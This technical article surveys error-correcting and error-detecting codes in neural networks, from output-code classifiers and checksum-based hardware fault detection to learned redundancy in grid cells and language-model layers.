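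In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (1995), Dietterich and Bakiri gave each class a codeword from an error-correcting code. For the ten digits, they showed a 15-bit code in which any two codewords differ in at least seven positions. A separate function learns each bit. The first learns to output 1 for even digits and 0 for odd ones, and the second learns to output 1 for 0, 4, 5, 8 and 9. To classify a new image, the program runs all 15 functions and picks the class whose codeword is nearest to the resulting string in Hamming distance.

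The codewords for 0 (110000101001101) and 4 (111010110010001) differ in seven positions. If the image shows a 4 and any three functions output the wrong bit, the string is still closer to the codeword for 4 than to any other. If the functions get four of those seven positions wrong, the string is closer to the codeword for 0, and the program reports a 0.

Dietterich and Bakiri treated learning as a communication problem. The correct class is the message, and the channel consists of the input features, the training examples and the learning algorithm, any of which can corrupt the message. Earlier designers had often chosen bits for their meaning, such as "contains a vertical line", and in one such code the digits 4 and 5 differed by only one bit. Codewords that differed in many bits gave better accuracy on a range of tasks, both with decision trees and with the neural networks of the time.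 The experiments were small by current standards (the largest training set had 16,000 examples), but the design is still in use.

However, the program only corrects errors. It always chooses the nearest codeword, even when the string is far from all of them, so it never reports that something has gone wrong.

### Check bits and the option to reject

*Deep Neural Networks Classification via Binary Error-Detecting Output Codes* (2021) used a code for detection. A single network takes a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, and outputs ten numbers between 0 and 1, which the program rounds to bits. The code is a CRC with four message bits and six check bits, so it has 16 codewords, of which ten stand for classes and six are spare. The program declines to answer if the syndrome of the ten bits is nonzero or if they form a spare codeword. Only 10 of the 1,024 possible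 strings lead to an answer, so ten random bits would pass about 1% of the time.

The network has to learn both the message bits and the check bits from examples, and it produces both from the same photograph, whereas a sender computes the check bits from the message bits. A nonzero syndrome proves that at least one of the ten bits is wrong, whichever class is correct, but a zero syndrome proves only that the bits are consistent with each other.

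The method performed about as well as the standard design, in which the program declines to answer when the highest class probability is low. The two were similar in accuracy, in the share of given answers that were right, and in how they handled photographs unlike the training data. The formal ability to detect errors therefore gave no clear advantage over an ordinary confidence threshold, probably because a network's errors are correlated, as the paper notes.

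### Sixteen networks and a Reed-Muller code

In *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023) combined correction with rejection and used a separate network for each bit. Reed-Muller codes come from polynomials. For handwritten digits, they used all polynomials of the form *c*₀ + *c*₁*z*₁ + *c*₂*z*₂ + *c*₃*z*₃ + *c*₄*z*₄, where every coefficient and variable is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Evaluating a polynomial at all 16 combinations of the four variables gives a 16-bit codeword. The five coefficients give 32 codewords, and any two differ in at least eight positions. Ten of the codewords represent the digits.

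With a minimum distance *d* = 8, the code can correct *t* = ⌊(*d* − 1)/2⌋ = 3 errors. The system classifies an image as follows:

1. Each of the 16 networks receives the image and outputs a number, which the program turns into a 1 if it is at least 0.5 and a 0 otherwise.
2. If the 16 bits exactly match a digit's codeword, the program accepts that digit.
3. If they do not match but lie within *t* flips of a digit's codeword, the program corrects them to that codeword. No string can be within three flips of two codewords that are eight apart, so the choice is never ambiguous.
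4. Otherwise the program rejects the image.

The user can also set *t* lower than 3. Fentham and colleagues tested each setting on ordinary digits from the MNIST dataset, on random noise and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The noise and the clothing pictures contain no digits, so the right response is always to reject these inputs.

| Corrections allowed | Digits right | Digits rejected | Digits wrong | Noise accepted | Clothing accepted |
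|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.08% | 3.85% | 0.07% | 0.61% | 5.99% |
| 1 | 97.80% | 2.11% | 0.09% | 5.03% | 16.00% |
| 2 | 98.75% | 1.01% | 0.24% | 17.90% | 34.65% |
| 3 | 99.14% | 0.46% | 0.40% | 48.93% | 66.00% |

Correction works well on digits. Allowing up to three corrections instead of none turns about 3% of the images from rejections into right answers and only 0.33% into wrong ones. But with three corrections the system also labels two thirds of the clothing pictures as digits, because each codeword then accounts for 697 strings instead of one (itself, 16 strings one flip away, 120 two flips away and 560 three flips away).

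That arithmetic explains only part of the problem, because even on meaningless input, the outputs of the 16 networks fall into the patterns of real digits far more often than independent bits would. With corrections allowed, the ten codewords account for 6,970 of the 65,536 possible strings, so 16 independent coin tosses would pass 10.6% of the time, but the system accepted 48.93% of the noise images. With no corrections allowed, coin tosses would pass 0.015% of the time, and the system accepted 0.61% of the images, about 40 times as many.

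Fentham and colleagues got better results on the clothing with a simpler design, in which 16 ordinary networks, each trained to recognise all ten digits, voted on the answer. When it accepted only unanimous votes, this system classified 97.27% of the digits correctly and rejected nearly every clothing picture. The coded system with no corrections got 96.70% of the digits right and accepted 3.93% of the clothing. At one setting, a single network with a trained confidence output rejected 99% of the clothing and still got 99.46% of the digits right. Fentham and colleagues suggest that a network that only has to sort digits into two groups may rely on simple visual features that clothing shares.

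### Errors that the bits share

A code that corrects three errors can do so whatever their cause, but how often more than three occur depends on whether the errors tend to fall on the same images. Suppose each of the 15 functions in Dietterich and Bakiri's code is wrong on 10% of images, independently of the others. More than three are then wrong on 5.6% of images. Suppose instead that 20% of images are hard to read, and that each function does no better than a coin toss on those and makes no errors on the rest. Each function is still wrong on 10% of images, but more than three are wrong on 19.6%.

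Dietterich and Bakiri required each bit to divide the classes into two groups in a different way, because a learning algorithm makes similar mistakes on similar divisions. Swapping the two groups doesn't help, since an algorithm that confuses even digits with odd ones also confuses odd ones with even ones. With *k* classes there are at most 2^(*k*−1) − 1 useful divisions, which is 3 for three classes and 15 for five.

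Functions that answer different questions can still make errors together, because they all receive the same image. If someone writes a 4 that looks like a 9, each function may give the right bit for a 9. Together the bits form the codeword for 9, so no check fails. In coding theory, this is an undetectable error.

Fentham and colleagues' results on a harder dataset show how common this is. EMNIST has 47 classes of handwritten digits and letters, and the system used 32 networks with codewords that differed in at least 16 positions. With no corrections allowed, 70.02% of the images produced the right codeword and 2.26% produced the exact codeword of a different character. For each of those errors, at least 16 networks had to be wrong in a pattern that matched the other character's codeword. If the networks erred independently, the 70.02% would imply that each was wrong about 1.1% of the time,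 and such an error would occur less than once in 10²⁹ images. But a handwritten capital O and a zero can have the same shape, and no code applied to the outputs can tell them apart.

Deliberate attacks exploit the same weakness. An attacker can alter an image slightly so that a network misreads it, and the altered image often fools other networks too. Fentham and colleagues made such images using a separate network and tested the coded system on them. Correction helped under a mild version of one attack. The coded system got 93.4% of the digits right and 4.1% wrong, while the voting networks got 84.3% right and 15.7% wrong. Under the strongest version, 43.5% of the images produced the exact codeword of a wrong digit even with no corrections allowed.

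A theoretical successor to this work explains why longer codes do not solve the problem. In *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) analysed functions that estimate the probability of each bit with some random noise, and had a computer check the proofs. To classify an input, the program compares the total scores of the correct class and a rival, which can differ only at the *d* positions where their codewords differ. The correct class's average lead grows in proportion to *d*. If the noise in each function is independent, the total noise grows only with √*d*, because independent errors partly cancel, so the chance of picking the rival falls exponentially as *d* increases. For one family of codes, with a probability of 0.5 for the most likely class, 0.25 for the runner-up and a noise variance of 1, that chance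 eventually halves with every 4.6 additional positions.

When the noise belongs to a class, however, extra positions stop helping, because the noise grows in proportion to *d*, just as the lead does. For example, something about an image that distorts the evidence for the digit 4 distorts every function in the same direction relative to the side of the split the 4 is on. In one of Kumoi and colleagues' examples, a code of any length performs no better than a code with a distance of 10 would under independent noise. In their tests on real photographs, greater distance reduced the error at first, but on the datasets with more classes the benefit levelled off at a moderate distance.

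Their theorems also cover only the error beyond that of the best possible classifier. If the most likely class for an image has a probability of 0.5, even that classifier is wrong on half of such images, and a perfect code can at best match it. Wrong labels in the training data are a worse problem. If people had consistently labelled a certain style of 7 as a 1, all 16 networks would learn the bits for 1, and the system would accept the wrong digit without correcting any bits.

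### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Codes in a network's arithmetic have the more modest purpose of detecting hardware faults. The usual method is algorithm-based fault tolerance, which Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced in 1984. It suits neural networks because most of a layer's work is multiplying a matrix of hidden states by a matrix of weights.

Let each row of *A* be the hidden state of one token, and let *B* hold the weights:

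| *A* | *B* | *AB* |
|---|---|---|
| 1  2 | 5  6 | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | 7  8 | 43  50 |

The bottom right entry of the product, for example, is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. To check the product, the machine adds up the columns of *A* to get (4, 6), then multiplies this row by *B* to get (4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8) = (62, 72). The columns of *AB* must have the same sums, because adding the rows before multiplying gives the same result as adding them afterwards. Here the sums match, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If a fault changes 50 to 58, the column sums become (62, 80), and the second no longer matches.

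The difference between the two rows of sums, here (0, 8), works like a syndrome, because it depends only on the error.

More checks can locate the error. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes a version that assumes at most one fault per row and calculates a plain sum and a position-weighted sum for each row. The second row of the product should have a plain sum of 43 + 50 = 93 and a weighted sum of 1 × 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, and the machine can compute both from *A* and *B* without using the product. After the fault, the sums are 101 and 159, too high by 8 and 16. Since 16/8 = 2, the error is in the second entry, and subtracting 8 restores the 50.

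As with any code, some errors go undetected. If faults add 8 to both 19 and 50 and subtract 8 from both 22 and 43, every plain row and column sum stays the same. Random faults are very unlikely to produce such a pattern, and the weighted sums would detect this one.

Checksums add little arithmetic. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, and one row of checksums adds about 17 million. The actual overhead is higher because the machine also has to add up the results and compute how large a mismatch to tolerate. Gao and colleagues measured a total overhead of about 12% on an AI accelerator, compared with more than 200% for duplicating the computation. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead of 6–13% for the checksums alone when language models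 generate text.

### A single check for attention

The checksum works because matrix multiplication is linear, but some steps in a language model are nonlinear. One of them is in attention, which lets a token's hidden state draw on those of other tokens. For each token, the model scores every token it can draw on, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 (as it does to turn logits into probabilities), and uses the weights to average the tokens' value vectors, which are lists of numbers. The conversion is the nonlinear step, and engineers used to check the matrix multiplications before and after it separately.

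Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, replaced these with a single check called Flash-ABFT. Suppose a token gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens with value vectors (2, 4) and (6, 10). The output is 0.75 × (2, 4) + 0.25 × (6, 10) = (3, 5.5), whose entries add up to 8.5. The entries of the value vectors add up to 6 and 16, and 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 16 is also 8.5. The hardware therefore only has to store each value vector's sum as one extra entry and weight it like the others. In a simulated chip design, the check added at most 5.3% to the chip's area and less than 1.9% to its energy use.

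Titopoulos and colleagues tested the check by flipping random bits in the simulated chip's registers while the chip ran the first attention layer of four language models. The check detected 96.9–98.9% of the faults, depending on the model. In another 0.6–2.7% of cases, it raised a false alarm because the fault had hit the checking circuit, just as a flipped parity bit makes a receiver reject an intact message. The check missed the remaining 0.3–0.5%.

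However, the equation can't detect a fault that changes a score before the attention weights are computed. Both sides use the same weights, so the output and its checksum are wrong in the same way and still agree. Detecting this kind of fault requires another comparison, such as a separate check on the scores.

### Rounding and real hardware faults

The sums in the examples above match exactly, but computers round, and two ways of computing the same sum can round differently. The problem is severe in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training that can represent 300 and 302 but not 301. A check therefore has to ignore differences below some threshold, so it misses any fault smaller than that.

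*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tried checksums on machines with real faults. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to such faults, and Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and ran the same training on each of them and on a healthy machine. The healthy machines all produced identical results, so any difference from those results revealed a fault. Directly comparing the layers' outputs found faults on 12 of the 15 machines.

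The checksums did much worse. In a separate run with more precise 32-bit numbers, they raised frequent alarms on only one machine. Ma and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Many of the errors may have been too small or too rare to exceed the threshold. Running the checks may have lowered the load on the machines, and these faults seem to occur more often under heavy load. Some faults may also have occurred outside the matrix multiplications.

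In bfloat16, the same check raised false alarms on healthy machines. The check's threshold comes from a theorem about rounding error that holds only if *nu* ≤ 0.01, where *n* is the number of products in each sum and *u* is the relative size of a rounding step. With *n* = 4,096, *nu* is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but 32 for bfloat16, so the theorem does not apply there. Ma and colleagues concluded that recomputation may be the most reliable option. They proposed using a spare copy of the model to repeat one machine's share of each training step and comparing the results.

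Gao and colleagues instead calculated a threshold from the average, largest and smallest values in each row of the matrices. It produced no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each configuration. With this threshold, however, the check misses smaller faults. The table gives its detection rates for single flipped bits in bfloat16 matrices of moderate size, across four kinds of test data.

| Fault changes a value by a factor of | Share of faults detected |
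|---|---|
| 2 | 0–20% |
| 4 | 36–70% |
| 16 | 73–100% |
| 256 or more | over 99.8% |

On larger matrices, where more rounding error accumulates, detection of sixteenfold changes fell to between 0% and 68%. Much of this drop is avoidable because accelerators usually add up bfloat16 products in 32-bit precision and round only the final result. A check that runs before that rounding can use a threshold about 1,000 times smaller.

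Altenbernd and colleagues tested an even cruder check based on the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which no entry of a product can exceed the length of its row in *A* times the length of its column in *B*. In the example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and the column (6, 8) has length 10, so the bottom right entry cannot exceed 50. The check would reject 58 but accept 42, an error that a checksum would catch. In the main layers of four language models, this check retained 99% of the detection ability of Gao and colleagues' method and reduced the overhead of verification by 87%. Both methods mostly catch faults that make a number enormous, and most of the smaller faults that Altenbernd and colleagues injected left the generated text unchanged.

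The crude inequality check did poorly on routers, where it retained only 55% of the checksums' detection ability. A router is a small layer in some models that scores several subnetworks and sends each token to the ones with the highest scores, so a small error can change which subnetworks receive the token.

### What a matching checksum certifies

Both kinds of check cover one multiplication at a time. A language model stores some of its intermediate results and reuses them for every later token. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that once a corrupted value is in this store, later steps compute with it correctly, so the checks on those steps pass.

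The weights are also an input to the multiplication. If better training would have produced a 9 where *B* has an 8, the bottom right entry of the product should have been 54 instead of 50. But the machine computes the checksum from the same *B*, so the column sums still match at (62, 72). The equation holds for every possible *B*, so a matching checksum is evidence that the machine applied the weights correctly, but it doesn't indicate whether the weights are good.

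A hardware fault during training can even cause an error of this kind. On one of the faulty machines that Ma and colleagues used, the training loss jumped near the end of a run, and the finished model answered none of the questions in a reading test correctly. A healthy machine running that model would compute each wrong answer exactly as the weights specify, so the checksums would match. They would also match for a network that had learned a false claim from its training text, such as that the Seine is the longest river in France.

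## Redundancy that networks and brains develop without design

Engineers add redundancy because channels are noisy, and a learning system might develop it for the same reason. Neurons often misfire, so a brain needs some protection against errors. A language model normally trains on hardware that almost never fails, so there is no obvious reason for it to develop redundancy. Researchers have found redundancy in both, but most of it masks errors without making them detectable.

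### Training with unreliable units

In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes* (1992), Judd and Munro trained small networks to pass a symbol through a noisy hidden layer. A typical network had 16 inputs, 30 hidden units and 16 outputs. Exactly one input was on at a time, and the network had to turn on the matching output. Each hidden unit produced a value between −1 and 1. During training, the program picked hidden units at random and multiplied their values by −1, the equivalent of flipping a bit. The 16 patterns of hidden values served as codewords, which nobody had specified in advance.

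Four bits are enough to distinguish 16 symbols, so 30 units leave plenty of room for redundancy. Judd and Munro measured the distances between the patterns in 100 networks for each flip probability from 0 to 0.4. Both the average and the minimum distance grew as flips became more common in training. With flip probabilities above 0.25, the minimum distance lay between two limits from coding theory, the Gilbert bound (a distance that some code is certain to achieve) and the Elias bound (an upper limit for long codes). The usual formulas put these at about 9 and 12 flips for a code of this size. A code with a minimum distance of 9 can correct any four flips. A designer could do better at this short length, since repeating a well-known 15-bit code twice gives 16 codewords that are all 16 flips apart.

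The wider spacing made the networks more reliable. In a version with eight symbols, networks trained with more flips made fewer mistakes when tested with flips. Training without flips did not spread the patterns out nearly as well, so much of the spacing came from the noise.

The networks also adapted their codes to the type of noise. In one experiment, six hidden units formed two groups of three, and at most one unit in each group flipped at a time. The network learned to transmit four symbols with a code equivalent to 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. A majority vote within each group corrects one flip per group, which was all that this noise could cause. The code cannot correct two flips in arbitrary positions, because some codewords are only three flips apart. The network needed an extra layer of two reliable units for decoding, because a single layer of weights cannot take both votes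 and then identify the symbol.

Judd and Munro also varied how often each symbol occurred. Symbols that occurred more often moved further from the others, as did symbols that triggered more flips. The networks gave more protection to the symbols that caused most of the errors in training, whereas an engineer's code usually protects every message equally.

### Grid cells as an error-correcting code

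The brain has had to work with unreliable neurons throughout its evolution. In 2011, Sreenivasan and Fiete argued that grid cells, which help mammals keep track of where they are, form a powerful error-correcting code. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and all the cells in a module have the same spacing between these places. A single module therefore gives the animal's position within a repeating tile, but not which tile the animal is in. *Efficient and flexible representation of higher-dimensional cognitive variables with grid cells* explains that several modules together can identify a position over a range far larger than any one tile.

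As a simplified example of this redundancy, suppose the readings of four modules repeat every 3, 4, 5 and 7 steps along a corridor. At step 7, the readings are the remainders 1, 3, 2 and 0. Together, the four readings can distinguish 420 positions, but suppose the corridor has only 12, numbered 0 to 11. Positions that share two readings are at least 12 steps apart, so any two positions in this corridor differ in at least three of the four readings. If noise changes the third reading from 2 to 4, step 7 is still the only position that matches three readings, so a decoder can correct the error.

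Real grid readings are continuous, and noise affects all of them slightly. Sreenivasan and Fiete calculated that an ideal observer could still estimate position from them far more accurately than from the known sensory and motor codes, and that a simple neural network could correct the errors. The advantage is especially large when noise builds up over repeated rounds and the network corrects it each time. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues later used such codes to design artificial networks that tolerate faulty neurons (*Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes*, 2022).

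Even a very good code cannot detect an error that moves all the readings consistently. An animal updates its estimated position from its own movements. If it overestimates how far it has walked, every module can shift to the reading for the wrong place. The readings then agree with one another, so comparing modules doesn't reveal the mistake. Kiah Hardcastle, Surya Ganguli and Lisa Giocomo found in 2015 that grid cells accumulate error with time and distance, and that encounters with walls, which supply information from outside the code, correct it. Their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Grid Cells Help Mice Mentally Map Their Location in the Dark*, describes this error as systematic drift.

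### Why receptive fields make a poor code

Many neurons have a simpler arrangement, in which each responds to one continuous range of stimuli, called its receptive field. For example, a neuron in the visual system may fire when a line is tilted between 30 and 60 degrees. If we write 1 for each neuron that fires and 0 for each that does not, every angle produces a string of bits.

These strings are highly redundant. Suppose 75 neurons each cover one range of angles. The ranges have 150 edges, which divide the full circle of orientations into at most 150 regions, each with its own string. Distinguishing 150 regions takes about 7.2 bits, so roughly 90% of the 75 bits are redundant, compared with 12.5% in an eight-bit parity code.

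Curto, Itskov and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective*, tested whether this redundancy helps to correct errors. They simulated receptive-field codes of 75 neurons for angles and for positions in a square room, and compared them with random codes that had the same number of neurons and codewords and about the same share of 1s. They flipped bits at random in 10,000 codewords from each code and used the best available decoder to recover the originals. The receptive-field codes recovered fewer than 80% of the codewords in every condition, while the random codes recovered nearly all of them when neurons rarely fired by mistake.

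The receptive-field codes did badly because neighbouring codewords typically differ in only one bit. As the angle of a line changes, it crosses the edge of one neuron's range at a time, so two neighbouring regions differ only in whether that neuron fires. If it misfires, the two regions can't be told apart, because the other 74 neurons respond the same way in both. Most codewords in a random code differ from each other in many more bits.

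Curto and colleagues suggest that the brain's codes correct errors poorly because they also preserve the similarity between stimuli, which is useful to the brain. In a receptive-field code, similar stimuli have similar codewords, so later neurons can estimate the similarity of two stimuli from the overlap between their codewords. In the random codes, the distance between two codewords was unrelated to the distance between the stimuli. The two goals conflict because error correction needs every codeword to be far from the others, but preserving similarity places some of them close together.

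Receptive-field codes lose little accuracy compared with random codes if the brain can tolerate small errors. When Curto and colleagues accepted answers close to the right one, the receptive-field codes soon matched the random codes as the tolerance increased, and sometimes did better. For angles, a tolerance of about 5% was enough, roughly in line with the 4 to 12 degrees (out of 180) by which people misjudge orientation. The simulations used idealised neurons and independent noise, but the geometry behind the result does not depend on those details.

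The same geometry is more of a problem for factual answers. Reading a line's angle as 32 degrees instead of 30 rarely matters, but naming the Seine instead of the Loire as the longest river in France is wrong, however similar the two rivers are. A language model also benefits from giving similar things similar hidden states, since it can then apply what it learned about one river to another. To the extent that it does this, the hidden states for plausible wrong answers will lie close to those for the right ones.

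### Bit flips in three language models

Language models tolerate many hardware faults even though few occur during training. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights (Phi, DeepSeek and Gemma) on 13 tasks, including multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. In each trial they flipped one bit, either in a weight or in a value the model had just computed. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by no more than about 5 percentage points on any task.

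To compare layers, Huang and colleagues introduced the same kind of fault into different blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up a model. Without faults, Phi answered 85.2% of a set of science questions correctly. It scored between 81.3% and 82.2% with a fault in any one of its first 29 blocks, and between 80.2% and 80.4% with a fault in one of the last three. In the other models too, faults in the last three or four blocks lowered accuracy more than earlier faults did. Later layers thus compensate for some of the damage from earlier ones, but the protection is modest, since even the early faults lowered Phi's accuracy by at least 3 points.

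The differences within a block were larger. Each block expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers and later compresses it back to its original length. The expansion step tolerated faults best and the compression step worst. The table gives accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, when the fault was in the compression step of the last block.

| Model | No fault | Fault in the last compression step |
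|---|---|---|
| Phi | 84.0% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek | 82.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemma | 85.0% | 74.6% |

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the change in length. In the expanded list, many thousands of other numbers dilute a disturbance, whereas compression concentrates it in fewer numbers. Position may also matter, because the output of the last compression step goes almost directly into the logits and no later block can reduce the error.

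The effect of an error also depends heavily on which bit flips. The models stored numbers in a 16-bit format in which five bits, the exponent, set the scale. Flipping the highest of these can turn 0.5 into 32,768. When Huang and colleagues flipped that bit in Phi, accuracy on BoolQ fell to 62.8%, while flips in every other position left it above 80%. The model tolerates small changes to a number far better than huge ones, even though both kinds of error have a Hamming distance of one.

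These results suggest that checksums are most useful where the model has the least built-in protection. Huang and colleagues attached them only to multiplications that shorten the list or keep its length the same. This covered about 31–32% of the multiplication work and prevented 80–90% of the accuracy loss, depending on the model and task. They estimated the work by counting arithmetic operations, so the actual time saved may differ.

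### Stable regions in the hidden states

Models absorb small disturbances partly because many nearby hidden states lead to almost the same output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the hidden states *A* and *B* of two prompts after the first layer and gave the rest of the model the mixture *A* + α(*B* − *A*). They raised α gradually from 0 to 1 and measured at each step how far the final hidden state had moved.

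With two unrelated prompts, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped somewhere near the middle and hardly changed after that. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Each resembles the set of strings that a decoder assigns to a single codeword. Training creates these regions, since in networks with random weights the output changed almost in proportion to α. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

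A stable region can correspond to more than one fact. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of dust" and "a cloud of mist", the output changed gradually, which suggests that both hidden states lay in the same region. Stability also does not indicate truth. If an early mistake puts the hidden state well inside the region that leads to "Seine", the later layers will protect that answer from small disturbances just as they would "Loire".

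Models may need such protection because of how they store information. Researchers suspect that a language model represents more features than its hidden state has numbers, where a feature is something like a person's gender or the language of a text. The features would then have to share numbers, so each active feature would slightly disturb the others. A model that computes with features stored this way should remove small disturbances in arbitrary directions but preserve changes along the directions that represent features.

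Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this in six models. They found candidate feature directions by comparing pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated an early hidden state towards one direction, or towards a mixture of two, until the output changed by a set amount. If *x* and *y* are the shifts along the two directions, each divided by the shift that is enough on its own, the combinations that just reach this amount follow the equation

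*x*ᵖ + *y*ᵖ = 1

If *p* = 2, mixtures need the same overall shift as pure directions, so the model does not treat features specially. If *p* is larger, mixtures need a larger shift. The median *p* in the main model was 2.30 for the candidate features and about 2.02 for random directions. The other five models also had values above 2 for features.

The effect is consistent but small. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the required shift is 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times as large, or about 5% larger when *p* = 2.3. In a toy network with known features, *p* was between 3 and 3.4 and fell towards 2 as the test directions moved away from the true ones, so imperfect candidate directions may make the effect in real models look weaker than it is. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also point out that the flat regions may reflect general robustness rather than error correction.

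Even if the model does correct errors in this way, it would not catch a mistaken feature. The model has to preserve a shift from "he" to "she", for example, because the same shift would be correct in another context.

### The Hydra effect

Language models can also lose whole components and still give the same answer. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that deleting a middle layer or swapping two neighbouring ones left 72–95% of predictions unchanged. One likely reason is that each layer adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so information can bypass any single layer. Training may then produce many short, partly independent paths through the network.

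In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later layers also change their output when an earlier one is missing. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, a procedure called ablation. They then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's preferred answer.

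After some ablations, a later attention layer contributed more to the logit of the model's preferred answer. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some other late layers normally lower the preferred answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Together, the two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit for ablations in the middle of the model. For example, if the ablated layer had contributed 2.0 to the logit, the final logit fell by only about 0.6.

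This was surprising because the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, much as Judd and Munro flipped hidden units. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training itself occasionally breaks a component and so favors networks that still work without it.

How the later layers come to respond matters for error detection. A backup that switches on only when another component fails needs some signal of the failure, and that signal would work like a syndrome. But Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that no switch is necessary. In their account, some components always counteract a signal from earlier in the network. When an ablation removes that earlier signal, they stop counteracting it, and the answer partly recovers.

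Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models that had to judge statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried more than half of the signal for the answer. Instead of simply removing this signal, the researchers adjusted its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). If a backup switches on at some point, the contribution of a later component should stay flat and then rise. If the component always responds in proportion, its contribution should follow a straight line:

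contribution = *a* + γλ

Suppose *a* = 0.5 and γ = −1.5. In the intact model the component contributes −1, which counts against the answer. With no signal it contributes +0.5, which supports the answer. The component appears to have compensated for the missing signal, even though *a* and γ are the same in both cases.

Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative, as in the example. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues selected components associated with words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold across a whole model.

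Other experiments suggest that backups also exist. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in the early language model GPT-2 small. They removed the main heads for a simple grammatical task and looked for others that became important afterwards. Their method identified the known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When the researchers kept these heads from responding to the removal, the model did much worse.

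*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both effects in one model. As the experimenters removed, one by one, ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt, the backup response grew while the opposition from other heads fell almost to zero. However, a head can matter more after a removal even if nothing in the network detects it. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 small followed their straight-line rule, all with negative slopes.

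Whichever mechanism dominates, it preserves the answer the model was already going to give. This was useful in the tests by McGrath and colleagues, who used prompts the model could answer correctly, but the same mechanism can also preserve a learned error.

### Correcting an error without reporting it

An engineered receiver computes a syndrome before it corrects any errors, so it can also report how often they occur. Most of the learned redundancy described above provides no such information. For example, the networks that Judd and Munro trained turn on the most likely output whether or not any hidden units have flipped.

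A neural network can contain explicit checks if someone designs them. In *Associative content-addressable networks with exponentially many robust stable states*, Chaudhuri and Fiete (2017) built a network in which groups of neurons each monitor a few input neurons. A group settles into a "satisfied" state if its inputs form a permitted pattern and an "unsatisfied" state otherwise. The set of unsatisfied groups is a kind of syndrome, and it determines whether each input neuron flips.

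A network can satisfy every check and still settle on the wrong codeword. Take the seven-bit Hamming codeword 0110011 with bit 5 flipped, which breaks the first and third checks. A network that flips any bit that reduces the number of broken checks may start with bit 1, which repairs the first check, and then flip bit 4, which repairs the third. All the checks now pass, but the result is 1111111 instead of the original codeword. Chaudhuri and Fiete avoided this by connecting each input to several groups in a sparse random pattern, so that a wrong input leaves most of its groups unsatisfied. Their network reliably corrects errors that affect only a small fraction of the inputs.

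Language models can also recover from damaged input without flagging the damage. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small networks to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The training sequences were all intact, but the larger network still continued sequences correctly about half the time when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. Such sequences are highly redundant, since two neighbouring terms determine the rest. After further training on corrupted sequences, the network achieved the same accuracy with 90% of the numbers corrupted, much as training with flips had strengthened Judd and Munro's networks.

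When recovery fails, the output may give no sign of it. Garg and Beck therefore trained a probe on the early hidden states of larger language models to predict which damaged prompts would lead to failure, and it reached an average AUROC of 0.78. The 10% of prompts that the probe rated riskiest included about 26% of the failures. The hidden states thus contained some information about upcoming failures, but using it to flag them required an outside classifier trained on labelled examples.

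Huang and colleagues detected hardware faults by repeating part of the computation. The model generates the first token of its answer twice, and the system starts again if the two tokens differ. This caught 82% of the faults that lowered accuracy and added 3.4% to the time before the first token appeared. Most of the faults it missed had damaged the stored representation of the prompt, which both attempts use, so both produced the same wrong token.

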